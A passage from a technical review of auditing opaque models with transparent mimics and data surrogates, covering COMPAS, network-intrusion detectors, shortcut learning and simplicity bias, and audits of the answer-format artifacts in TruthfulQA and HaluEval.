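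Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose workings they knew. Besides the Chicago score, they used a formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It adds 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. With data from 126,457 stops in 2012, the mimic recovered these weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero.

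They then turned to COMPAS, the commercial score for the risk of reoffending, whose formula is secret.

| Feature | COMPAS compared with actual reoffending |
|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | Similar over most of the range |
| Age 20 to 70 | Similar |
| Age 18 and 19 | Score too low |
| Race | Score too high for Black defendants and too low for white defendants |
| Sex | Score too high for women and too low for men |

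Some of these groups were small. Only 3% of the defendants were aged 18 to 20, and 19% were women. The final paper reports a difference for defendants over 70, who made up 0.5%. However, an earlier version, *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation* by Tan, Caruana and colleagues, found too little evidence of one.

A bigger problem is that the COMPAS mimic did not match the COMPAS scores closely. Its typical error was about 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 10. The earlier version gives the standard deviation of the scores as 2.8, so the mimic explained only about half of their variance (1 − 2.0²/2.8² = 0.49). A random forest did no better, so the GAM's simplicity was probably not the cause.

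Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used information missing from the public records, so they tested whether the errors of the mimic and the data surrogate were correlated. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the two models should tend to make errors on the same people. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores. Adding 3,000 defendants to the mimic's training data barely improved it, which also suggests missing features rather than too few records.

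According to the earlier version, COMPAS doesn't take race as an input. If so, the mimic's race effect must come from something correlated with race, possibly a feature missing from the public records. The effect is evidence that Black defendants receive higher scores than white defendants with similar public records, but not of how COMPAS calculates those scores.

The fourth score came from Lending Club, a company that arranged loans between individuals, and covered loans made from 2007 to 2011. In the actual outcomes, having a mortgage increased the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the American housing crisis, than in later years. The mimic showed the same pattern, but much more weakly. Tan and colleagues think the company may have updated its score slowly as conditions changed.

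The earlier version adds that the score apparently did not depend on borrowers' income, although income helped to predict defaults. The company may have distrusted the income figures because borrowers reported them themselves. The mimic's predicted risk also rose twice as steeply with the interest rate as actual defaults did. However, lenders usually set the rate after judging the risk, so the rate may be a result of the score instead of an input. That would help explain why this mimic captured about 97% of the variation in the scores.

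### Trustee and the network-security models

A mimic can also be a decision tree. Jacobs and colleagues built a system called Trustee that extracts one from any model it can query:

1. Replace the labels in the training data with the opaque model's own outputs.
2. Fit a decision tree to a random sample of these records, such as 30%.
3. Find the held-out records on which the tree and the opaque model disagree, and add extra copies of them to the data.
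4. Repeat about 50 times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
5. Cut the tree down to the few branches that cover the most records.
6. Repeat the whole process about ten times and keep the tree that agrees most often with the others.

The last step guards against choosing a tree that depends on the chance selection of a sample. When Jacobs and colleagues left this step out and ran Trustee 50 times on one model, the trees mostly agreed with one another, but a few had an average agreement of only about 80%.

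One published neural network detects whether traffic passes through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts it. The network uses the first 784 bytes of each recorded session, and its reported results were nearly perfect. Trustee produced a tree that uses only three of those bytes and matches all of the network's decisions on the test data, a fidelity of 1.00.

All three bytes were in the technical information at the start of the recording, before any encrypted content. Every non-VPN recording included a block of hardware addresses, but about 90% of the VPN recordings did not. The missing block shifted the bytes that followed, so byte 49 usually held a code for the type of connection in VPN traffic and part of a hardware address in other traffic. The network seemed to have learned to tell these two file layouts apart.

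To test this, Jacobs and colleagues changed the three bytes in the VPN recordings to look like those in other traffic. If the network worked like the tree, it would misclassify every VPN recording. Its performance did not change, so they altered longer stretches of bytes.

| Bytes altered | Network's F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
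| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The tree had identified the right kind of shortcut but not the specific bytes the network depended on. The network could use many bytes near the start of the file, so losing three of them made no difference. Some of the drop in the last rows may have occurred because the altered files were strange, as with the pregnant men. Even so, the network still had most of each recording and did no better than chance.

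Heartbleed is a flaw in encryption software that lets an attacker trick a server into sending back private data from its memory. A random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017 detected these attacks with an F1 of 1.0, though the test data had as few as three examples. Trustee's full tree had 899 nodes, but the shortened tree identified every Heartbleed attack from a single feature, the size of the largest packet the server sent back.

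When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. In the dataset, the attackers had never closed their connections, so these times were unusually long. The team then generated 1,000 new attacks with the same software but closed each connection once the server had leaked its data. The forest missed all of them, so its F1 fell to 0.

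This result is also evidence against the tree's explanation. The new attacks had much shorter times but similar packet sizes, so a model that relied on packet size alone should still have caught them. The forest must have depended on the timing, or on something else that changed with it. Trustee reported a fidelity of 0.99 for this model, yet the short tree identified the wrong feature. The tree was still useful because it led the researchers to examine the attacks closely and design the test that exposed the problem.

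### What fidelity leaves out

Both trees matched their models closely on existing data, but not when the data changed. A mimic can also be misleading on ordinary data, as Eshbaugh (2025) found in *Faithful to What?*. He measured fidelity as the share of variation in a network's outputs that a linear mimic reproduces:

fidelity = 1 − (average of (F(x) − m(x))²) / (variance of F(x))

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the fidelity was 0.92. The next table shows how much of the variation in actual costs each model explained.

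| Model | Variation in actual costs explained |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear regression fitted to the actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear mimic of the network | 0.67 |

The network explained only 9 percentage points more of the variation than linear regression did. The mimic did not reproduce 8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and that 8% could account for nearly all of the network's advantage. For example, costs might rise steeply only for smokers who are also overweight. A network can learn this, but a linear mimic would have to spread the effect across all smokers and all overweight people. An auditor who studied the mimic would mostly see what the network has in common with linear regression.

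However, the mimic's 0.67 is surprisingly low. If the network's remaining errors had no linear pattern, its mimic and the ordinary regression would have nearly the same weights and therefore similar accuracy. The gap suggests that this network was systematically wrong, or that the training and test samples differed. Eshbaugh reports no error bars for these figures, so the exact size of the gap is less certain than the general point.

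The same arithmetic applies to a suspected artifact. Suppose the pneumonia network's outputs have a standard deviation of 1.2 in log-odds, and asthma lowers them by 0.80 for 10% of patients, independently of everything else. The asthma effect then accounts for 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.80² = 0.058 of a total variance of 1.44, or 4%. A mimic that missed this effect completely could still have a fidelity of 0.96, so the auditor should also measure fidelity among the asthmatic patients alone and check whether the mimic's outputs for them are too high on average.

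Fidelity can vary a lot between groups. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% by income. A linear mimic had a fidelity of about 0.65 in those areas but only 0.29 in the poorest tenth. In the richest tenth, fidelity was again about 0.65, even though the network's own predictions were much less accurate there. The mimic predicted actual prices in those areas better than the network did, which could not be seen from the fidelity figure.

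A more detailed mimic is usually more faithful but harder to read. In their study of stroke models, Liu and Yang compared mimics written by GPT-6 Astra with simpler ones fitted by an analyst. GPT-6 Astra's had a median of 128 terms and an average fidelity of 0.976, compared with 42 terms and 0.959 for the analyst's. Neural networks were the hardest to imitate. Even GPT-6 Astra's mimics differed from them by an average of 0.27 in log-odds, enough to obscure a small artifact, though probably not one as large as the asthma effect.

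For some opaque models, an exact mimic is possible. "Born-Again Tree Ensembles" describes a way to turn a random forest or a set of boosted trees into the smallest single decision tree that gives the same prediction for every possible input. The mimic's fidelity is then no longer in doubt, but finding the tree can take a lot of computation, and even the smallest one may be too large for a person to read.

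Otherwise, the auditor can check whether changing an input affects the mimic and the opaque model in the same way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a paper on using open language models to explain closed ones, treats this as a stricter requirement than matching outputs. The VPN tree would have failed this test, since changing three bytes reversed the tree's output for VPN recordings but did not affect the network's performance. For the pneumonia network, the auditor would switch the asthma flag in both models. If the mimic's output changes by −0.80 and the network's by −0.05, the mimic's asthma curve does not describe how the network uses that column, and the auditor should look for a substitute such as wheezing.

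## When a finding carries over to the opaque model

The tests described so far need a finished opaque model. Before one exists, an auditor with a data surrogate can only estimate how likely a network is to learn the pattern found in the surrogate. The pneumonia team treated it as nearly certain that a network would. There are good general reasons to expect a finding to carry over, but in several experiments networks relied on a simple pattern much less than the data would have allowed.

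### Why a network should learn the same pattern

Both models are trained to predict the same labels. If asthma goes with a lower death rate in the records, any model that uses asthma will predict those records better. In the invented pneumonia data, assigning every patient the average risk of 10.4% gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.334. Using separate death rates for patients with and without asthma lowers the loss by 0.6%. The gain is small because only a tenth of the patients have asthma, but training a network consists largely of adding up small gains. A network would probably miss this one only if other inputs already supplied the same information or if training stopped too soon.

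The other reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. The patterns a person can read in a transparent model are usually simple, so a network should learn them early.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's early performance a linear classifier can account for. Let F be the network's predictions at some point in training, L the linear classifier's predictions, and Y the true labels. The mutual information I(F;Y) is the amount by which knowing F reduces uncertainty about Y. The conditional mutual information

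I(F;Y|L) = H(Y|L) − H(Y|F,L)

is the amount by which F reduces the uncertainty for someone who already knows L. H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about the label. The part of the network's performance that the linear classifier accounts for is then

μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

Suppose the labels are evenly balanced and both classifiers are right 80% of the time, so that I(F;Y) is 0.28 bits. If they make identical predictions, F adds no information about Y to what L provides, and the linear classifier accounts for all of the network's performance. If their errors are independent, F adds 0.18 bits, and the linear classifier accounts for 34% of the network's performance. Any two accurate classifiers agree on some predictions, so Nakkiran and colleagues also calculated this percentage for an artificial classifier as accurate as the linear one but with random errors.

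The table gives the results at the point in training when the network first performed as well as the linear classifier.

| Task | Accuracy of best linear classifier | Share of network's performance explained by linear classifier | Share explained by random-error classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 79% | 52% |
| Photographs, animal or object | 75% | 80% | 31% |
| Photographs, first or last five of ten classes | 58% | 74% | 2% |
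| Simulated data with a wavy boundary | 80% | 74% | 27% |

The linear classifier explained most of the network's early performance on all four tasks. The amount it explained then stayed about level, even when training continued until the network fitted the whole training set. An 18-layer network progressed similarly through more complex stages. Small networks with two, four and six layers each explained about 70% of its performance at the corresponding point in training, compared with random-error figures of 20% to 40%.

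This supports carry-over but leaves two gaps. On the task with 58% accuracy, many different linear classifiers did about equally well, so Nakkiran and colleagues chose one by fitting it to the network's outputs. That classifier is a mimic model, and a data surrogate fitted to the labels might have been a different one. The measure also compares which cases the two models get right, not which features they use. A network that recognized asthmatic patients by their wheezing could score the same as one that used the asthma column.

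### What happens later in training

A network may learn a simple pattern early and rely on it less later. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited photographs so that each pixel's range of values matched that of another class. A dog edited to match the goldfish class still looks like a dog, but with reddish fur. Between about 16 and 4,096 training steps, image networks tended to label such pictures as the class they were edited to match, most often at around 512 steps. The effect faded with more training.

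This is compatible with the finding that networks retain the linear classifier, because the test images differed. Nakkiran and colleagues used ordinary images, on which simple and complex features usually point to the same answer, while in the edited photographs they point to different answers. A trained network can therefore still be right wherever the linear classifier is right, but for different reasons. An auditor should expect a network to rely on the surrogate's pattern at some point in training, and should test whether it still does at the end.

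Language models follow a similar order. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, generated copies of a text collection that kept only the relationships among a few words at a time. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, stopped improving on the simplest copies after about 60 passes through the training data but kept improving on copies with more complex relationships.

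Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 snapshots of language models in training, with up to 12 billion parameters. They tried to predict the probability each model gave to a word from three quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. Early in training, the share of the variation these quantities explained peaked at between 86% and 98%. It then fell, most of all in the largest models, but stayed above 50%. Simple patterns therefore still describe much of what a language model does, but less of what larger models do. Today's leading models have far more than 12 billion parameters, so the share may be even lower for them.

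*Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks first learn the most frequent patterns, which merely tend to be simple. If so, a network would learn a simple rule about a rare group of patients later than the theory of simplicity bias suggests. However, more training doesn't always move a network past a simple rule. According to *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), transformers trained on noisy inputs can settle on a function simpler than the true one.

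### Predictivity and availability

A data surrogate mostly measures how well a feature predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this predictivity, the share of examples in which the feature points to the correct label. The paper contrasts it with availability, how easily a model can extract the feature from its input. A highly available feature can influence a network more than its predictivity justifies.

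To separate the two, they generated 3,200 training examples from two hidden features. The core feature pointed to the correct label 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature did so no more often. They mixed both features into the 100 numbers that the network received, and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution. The steps after training were:

1. Run 900 test points through the network, covering the combinations of the two features evenly.
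2. Calculate how closely the network's answers follow the shortcut and subtract how closely they follow the core feature. The result is the network's reliance on the shortcut.
3. Subtract the reliance of the best possible classifier, because some use of a predictive shortcut is justified. The result is the shortcut bias, on a scale from −1 to 1.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and one such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear models had little bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced it.

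Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for very wide networks with two layers and a common kind of nonlinear unit. Feature 1 has more influence than feature 2 when

a1 × μ1 > a2 × μ2

where a is a feature's amplification and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04. The 85% feature therefore has more influence once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the 90% feature. In a linear network, amplification makes no difference. The derivation depends on several approximations and predicts only which feature has more influence, not by how much.

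The same thing happened with photographs. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds on land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. As Hermann and colleagues made the background a better guide to the label, the network's accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell far more than it would for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, raised that accuracy. These changes made the network rely less on the background, even though the background predicted the label just as well as before.

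A data surrogate would not reflect this difference, because an auditor who gives it one column for the bird and one for the background makes both equally easy to use. Multiplying a column by 64 does not change a decision tree or an EBM, which depend only on the order of the values. So a surrogate may put too much weight on a pattern that a network can barely extract, or too little on a weak pattern that takes up most of the image. In a table of patient records, a column with unusually large numbers, or several columns that repeat the same information, may be more available to a network. This is plausible, but the experiments did not include such tables.

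Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, measure availability on real images. They use the neural tangent kernel, a table K that shows how strongly a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. For a set of labels g, coded as +1 and −1, availability is

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² × ‖K‖)

Availability is high when examples with the same label strongly influence one another, so that the network learns the labels quickly. One test used a network pretrained on other photographs and two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces where the task was to recognize blonde hair. On both, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels. But Lim and colleagues had chosen the shortcut labels by examining the network's predictions, which partly guaranteed this result. On a dataset of dogs and cats, where coat colour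 was the shortcut, pretraining reversed the preference between shortcut and true labels.

Their theory also includes a kind of shortcut that linear models share with networks. When one pattern covers most of the training examples, a linear network gives that pattern more weight, provided the examples within each group vary. Suppose one group holds 47.5% of the examples and another 2.5%, with each group's centre at distance 1 from the origin. If the variance within groups is 1, the larger group's direction gets about 13 times the weight of the smaller group's. If the variance is 0.01, it gets only 1.4 times as much. A linear surrogate should therefore be good at revealing shortcuts caused by an overwhelming majority, but poor at revealing those caused by availability.

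### A hip-fracture network that relied on hospital data

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) report a case in which the finding carried over almost completely. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, and about 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. They also had data on the patients, such as age and recent falls, and on hospital procedures, such as which scanner was used and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

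A model that used only the hospital facts predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. The patient facts alone gave 0.79, and the image alone gave 0.78. Adding the image to the hospital facts did not improve the AUC. The image also predicted the scanner model with an AUC that rounds to 1.00.

Badgeley and colleagues tested what the image model relied on by rebuilding the test set and leaving the model unchanged. For each X-ray with a fracture, they chose one without a fracture from as similar a patient as possible. If the model could detect fractures, it should still have distinguished the two X-rays.

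| How the X-rays without fractures were chosen | AUC of image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar on all patient facts | 0.67 |
| Similar on all patient and hospital facts | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have done no better than chance. Matching on age and sex, as some other X-ray studies had done, would not have revealed the problem.

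The design of the image model probably contributed. A network trained on everyday photographs turned each X-ray into 2,048 numbers. The researchers reduced these to the ten combinations that varied most between X-rays, then fitted a logistic regression to those ten. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. A fracture can be a thin line in one small area, so the reduction may have kept information about the scanner and discarded most of the evidence of a break. Shrinking each image to 299 by 299 pixels probably also made fractures harder to detect.

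Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a network that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 on both randomly chosen and matched X-rays. Badgeley's team had fewer facts to match on, so they could have missed some reliance on hospital procedures, but it is hard to believe that those procedures alone could produce an AUC that high.

The Adelaide network was trained on about twice as many images, 12% of which showed fractures, and its labels were checked more carefully. Each image was cropped to the hip joint, which removed the edges of the X-ray, and kept at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Together, these steps made fractures easier for the network to detect. The hospital facts were also less strongly associated with fractures in Adelaide. With so many differences, the comparison can't show which ones mattered.

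### Inference models that still used the premise

The opposite result comes from natural language inference, where a classifier can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained two copies of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on SNLI. The copy given only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, and the copy given both the premise and the hypothesis was right 91% of the time.

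They then selected test pairs that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain an artifact. One of the two researchers rewrote each premise to change the correct label, but left the hypothesis alone. In one pair, the premise described a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis described her riding it in a desert. In the new premise, she rode the ox in the Sahara, so the correct label changed from contradiction to entailment. The other researcher labelled the edited pairs without knowing the intended answers, and the two agreed well (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is full agreement).

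On the 300 edited SNLI pairs, a model that relied only on the hypothesis would give its old answer and usually be wrong. The full RoBERTa model was right on about 73% of them, while a word-based model that also received both sentences was right on only 16%. RoBERTa scored about 75% on another 300 edited examples from a related task, deciding whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

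The artifacts still had some effect. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 91% to 73%, and it was right on only 42% of the pairs edited from neutral to entailment. It may still have treated an added detail or a reason as a sign of neutrality. Some of the drop could also come from edited pairs that people would disagree about. The title's claim that the models "don't" ignore context is fair if it means they don't ignore it completely.

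| | Hip fractures | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected cue | Hospital procedures | Wording of the hypothesis |
| Score from the cue alone | AUC 0.89 | 70% correct |
| Score of the opaque model | AUC 0.78 | 91% correct |
| Score after the change to the test | AUC 0.52 | 73% correct |

The second and third rows would have given an auditor an early hint. The hip-fracture model did worse than a model with no image, so its score gave no evidence that it could detect a fracture. RoBERTa did much better than its hypothesis-only copy, so it must have used the premise for some pairs. The SNLI test was also harsher, because its edits made the cue misleading, while matching patients in the hip-fracture test only made the cue useless.

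### Tests on other pretrained models

The SNLI result does not hold for every dataset. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, studied ten datasets with a test that needs no editing by hand:

1. Find the pairs that the model labels as related, for example as an entailment or a contradiction.
2. Replace one part, such as the premise, with the same part of a randomly chosen pair.
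3. Count how often the model changes its answer. The new pair is almost always unrelated, so a model that uses both parts should change it nearly every time.

They call the resulting percentage attentiveness. They checked 50 swapped pairs from each dataset by hand, and at least 92% were unrelated in every dataset except SNLI. Only 70% were unrelated in SNLI, because its captions describe such similar scenes, so they left it out.

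Where a partial-input baseline scored less than 10 percentage points above the majority-class score, attentiveness was high with three exceptions, the lowest of which was 78.7%. A high baseline score did not reliably predict attentiveness. On MultiNLI, the baseline was 26 points above the majority-class score, and attentiveness ranged from 46.9% to 81.8%. On datasets that ask questions about a passage, the baseline was at least 32 points above, yet attentiveness was above 95%.

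MultiNLI also shows that accuracy gives only a limited early hint of attentiveness. One model was right on 91% of its ordinary examples, far above the best hypothesis-only score of 62%, but its attentiveness was only 68.6%. It must have used the premise often, yet it kept its answer for almost a third of the swapped pairs. The swap test can also overstate a model's use of the premise. A model that only checks for shared words would pass, because randomly paired sentences share few.

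Examples in a prompt can induce reliance without further training. GPT-3, an early large language model, had an attentiveness of 92.9% on MultiNLI with instructions alone. With nine solved examples in the prompt, its attentiveness fell to 62.0%, though its accuracy rose. Elazar and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 may have memorized parts of the benchmark, which would also keep its answers from changing when the premise is swapped. Flan-T5-XL, a model trained on many tasks with instructions, stayed at about 99% with or without examples.

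More recent tests confirm that language models can learn simple cues, but to very different degrees. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) measures how much accuracy question-answering models lose when a cue no longer applies. ELECTRA-large lost at least 11% of its accuracy without a cue based on the answer's length, and 5% without one based on the answer's distance from the question's words in the passage. For three other cues, including whether the answer shares words with the question, the measured loss was under 1.5%. A simple model could learn all five cues, but ELECTRA-large relied heavily on only one.

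Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts for whether a review was positive. They found that specific attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between words, focused on the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. This is evidence from inside a language model that it can use a single-word cue of the kind that word counts reveal. But the researchers controlled the shortcut, and the question-answering study took its cues from earlier papers, so neither study shows how often a finding from a data surrogate carries over to a pretrained model.

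### Conditions that change the odds

The table lists the conditions with direct evidence first. For those marked "plausible", the evidence is an indirect argument or a comparison in which several things differed at once.

| Condition | Chance of carry-over | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The opaque model scores no higher than a model given only the cue | Higher | Seen in the hip-fracture study |
| The cue takes up much of the input | Higher | Controlled experiments by Hermann and colleagues |
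| Few training examples contradict the cue | Higher | Waterbirds experiments |
| The cue alone barely beats the majority-class score | Lower | Most models tested by Elazar and colleagues |
| The opaque model scores far above the cue alone | Lower for complete reliance only | SNLI for, MultiNLI as a warning |
| Data preparation blurs or removes the genuine evidence | Higher (plausible) | New York and Adelaide networks, which differed in many ways |
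| The model was pretrained on other data | Lower (plausible) | Dogs and cats for, Waterbirds and MultiNLI against |
| Training continues long after the model learns the cue | Lower (plausible) | Edited photographs, though not a test of artifacts |
| The cue affects only a small group | Lower (plausible) | Small gain in overall loss, and the argument about frequency |
| Several kinds of transparent model find the same pattern | Higher (plausible) | The pneumonia records, without a test of the network |

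By these standards, the pneumonia team's assumption was a reasonable bet. Asthma had its own column, so the network did not have to infer it from more complicated data. The network also performed only slightly better than logistic regression, which gave little sign that it had found a better rule. The main reason for doubt is that the network may have relied on a substitute column instead of the asthma column.

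## A complete audit of a text dataset

Nobody reported testing the pneumonia networks for the asthma pattern. Researchers have reported much more about TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. They have audited it twice with simple models, pruned it, and tested whether opaque models trained on it learn the patterns found in the audits.

### The questions and their answer formats

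For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They tested their first questions on GPT-3, dropped the ones it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. The best model at the time answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person.

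In the main task, a model writes an answer rather than choosing one. To help with scoring, Lin, Hilton and Evans listed several true and several false reference answers for each question. Many were paraphrases, so that a model's answer would probably resemble one of them. For a question about where Walt Disney's body is, the true answers include both the United States and Glendale, California.

They also used these reference answers for a multiple-choice test. In the form called MC1, one true answer appears with about four or five false ones. The original code calculated the probability the model gave to each answer separately and picked the highest, without ever showing the model the whole list. Other researchers later began to show all the options at once, which allows a model to compare them.

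### Two rules that ignore the question

Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, looked for ways to pick the right answer from the options alone. They studied 256 MC1 questions and found two rules:

1. Eliminate any option that implies another option. Only one can be correct, and if Jesus turned water into wine, then water can be turned into wine, so the first claim cannot be the answer.
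2. Choose the odd one out. One question asks what happens if you stare at your reflection in a lake. Five options predict drowning or some other misfortune, and the sixth is that nothing happens.

Both rules work because the false options are often paraphrases of the same misconception, so they resemble and imply one another, while the true answer is different from the rest. This wasn't a problem when the reference answers were used only to help with scoring.

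The audit combined the rules in a small decision tree. It applies each rule separately, sees which leaves fewer options, and guesses among those.

| Method | Accuracy on MC1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.4% |
| First rule | 49.2% |
| Second rule | 73% |
| Decision tree, in theory | 79.6% |
| Decision tree, as built | 66.6% |
| GPT-4 at its release, with the question | 60% |
| Best known score in November 2024, with the question | 80.8% |

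The theoretical figure comes from Turner's own labels for which options each rule would remove. A colleague later found a logical flaw in the first rule, so 49.2% is probably slightly too high, and 79.6% may also be too high.

The tree as built relies on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to judge which options imply others and which is the odd one out, so its inputs are opaque even though the tree itself is transparent. Gemini did not receive the question, but its factual knowledge could have influenced which option it picked as odd. It might even have memorized the benchmark, which had been public for three years. Some of the 66.6% may therefore reflect knowledge instead of clues in the format. This is less of a concern for the first rule, because recognizing that one statement implies another takes little factual knowledge.

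### Answer length in HaluEval

The same audit found a simpler fault in HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations (false statements that language models make up). *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) took 10,000 questions with known answers and had ChatGPT write a plausible false answer to each. The model being tested receives one of the two answers and has to classify it as correct or false.

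Turner and Kurzeja found that labeling every HaluEval answer longer than 27 characters as false is correct 93.3% of the time. Similar rules were correct for 82.6% of the dialogues and 67.4% of the summaries. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also reports a consistent length pattern across the three tasks.

The instructions to ChatGPT probably explain much of this, since they allowed a false answer to be at most about five words longer than the correct one. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), the second TruthfulQA audit, reports that the correct answers average 2.3 words and the false ones 11.2. ChatGPT therefore went well past the limit, but even answers within it would often have been easy to spot.

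Yet ChatGPT scored only 62.6% on these questions when Li and colleagues tested it. It could have scored over 90% using length alone, but a model used as a detector has no particular reason to treat long answers as false unless it has trained on HaluEval. The fault also affects HaluBench, a later benchmark that took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval.

### The new version of TruthfulQA

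Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), two of whom helped create TruthfulQA, responded to the first audit with a binary-choice version in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. They paired each true answer with one false answer, so neither option is the odd one out. They chose the false answers by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the true answer in format and length.

Evans and colleagues also tested models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 on both versions to see whether the old scores had been inflated. The scores correlated closely, and nearly every model did better with two options. If the models had been exploiting the extra false options, removing those options should have lowered their scores. They concluded that models had probably not used the tricks much, but recommended the new version in case future models do.

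The argument is sound but incomplete, because guessing is also easier with two options. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest. It would score 69% on MC1 and 80% on the new version. If it instead used the decision tree whenever it didn't know the answer, its score would fall from about 87% on MC1 to 80% on the new version. The results are therefore evidence against heavy use of the tricks, but they don't rule out lighter use. If the tricks raised the model's success on unknown questions from 22% to 40%, it would score 76% on MC1 and still improve to 80% on the new version.

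We can also infer little from these comparisons about models that receive solved examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 95.5% on MC1 with 256 solved examples in its prompt. It could have learned the tricks from the examples, or only that the benchmark favours sceptical answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans designed TruthfulQA for use without examples, and suspected that adding them would make models look more truthful than they are.

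### Six surface features

The second audit examined the new version, which has 790 pairs because 27 of the original questions lacked a selected false answer. Namjoo and colleagues described each answer with six features:

- whether it opens with a negation such as "No" or "There is no" (25% of true answers and 6% of false ones)
- the number of negation words (0.52 on average for true answers and 0.15 for false ones)
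- how often it hedges, with words such as "might" or "usually"
- the number of words (9.4 on average for true answers and 8.6 for false ones)
- the average length of its words
- the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

They fitted a logistic regression to these features and tested it on held-out pairs, keeping both answers to a question on the same side of the split. It labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. They then repeated the fit 10,000 times with the labels swapped at random within pairs. The average AUC was 0.497, and none of these fits did as well as the one with the real labels.

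Negation provides most of the signal. Without the two negation features, the AUC falls to 0.592. Removing only the opening-negation feature changes almost nothing, because the count of negation words includes the opening word. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones, which makes sense for a benchmark with so many superstitions.

Whether this pattern is an artifact depends on how the dataset is used, as in the asthma example. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer to a question about a misconception. But a model that denied whatever a question suggested would do well on TruthfulQA without knowing the facts, and it would fail on questions where the surprising claim is true. Someone who wants to measure knowledge should therefore treat the pattern as a fault.

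A more powerful classifier can score higher without the question, but its score is harder to interpret. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the answer options alone, and it chose the true answer in 83% of the new version's pairs. However, a language model may already have learned that watermelons don't grow in people's stomachs, so it can reject that answer without seeing the question. The six features contain no such knowledge, so their 68.9% is clearer evidence of a surface pattern.

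Namjoo and colleagues ran the same audit on 13 other benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 94.4% | 0.973 |
| MedHallu, medical hallucinations | 74.2% | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, binary-choice | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | 62.2% | 0.641 |
| SNLI | 55.8% | 0.591 |
| OpenBookQA, science questions | 75.0% | 0.542 |
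| PIQA, everyday physical knowledge | 50.2% | 0.509 |

OpenBookQA's 75.0% is only the majority-class score, because three-quarters of its options are wrong. SNLI looks cleaner in this audit than it is, because the six features don't include words like "sleeping" that predict its labels. An auditor who reuses a feature list from another dataset should add features suited to the new one.

### Pruning the pairs

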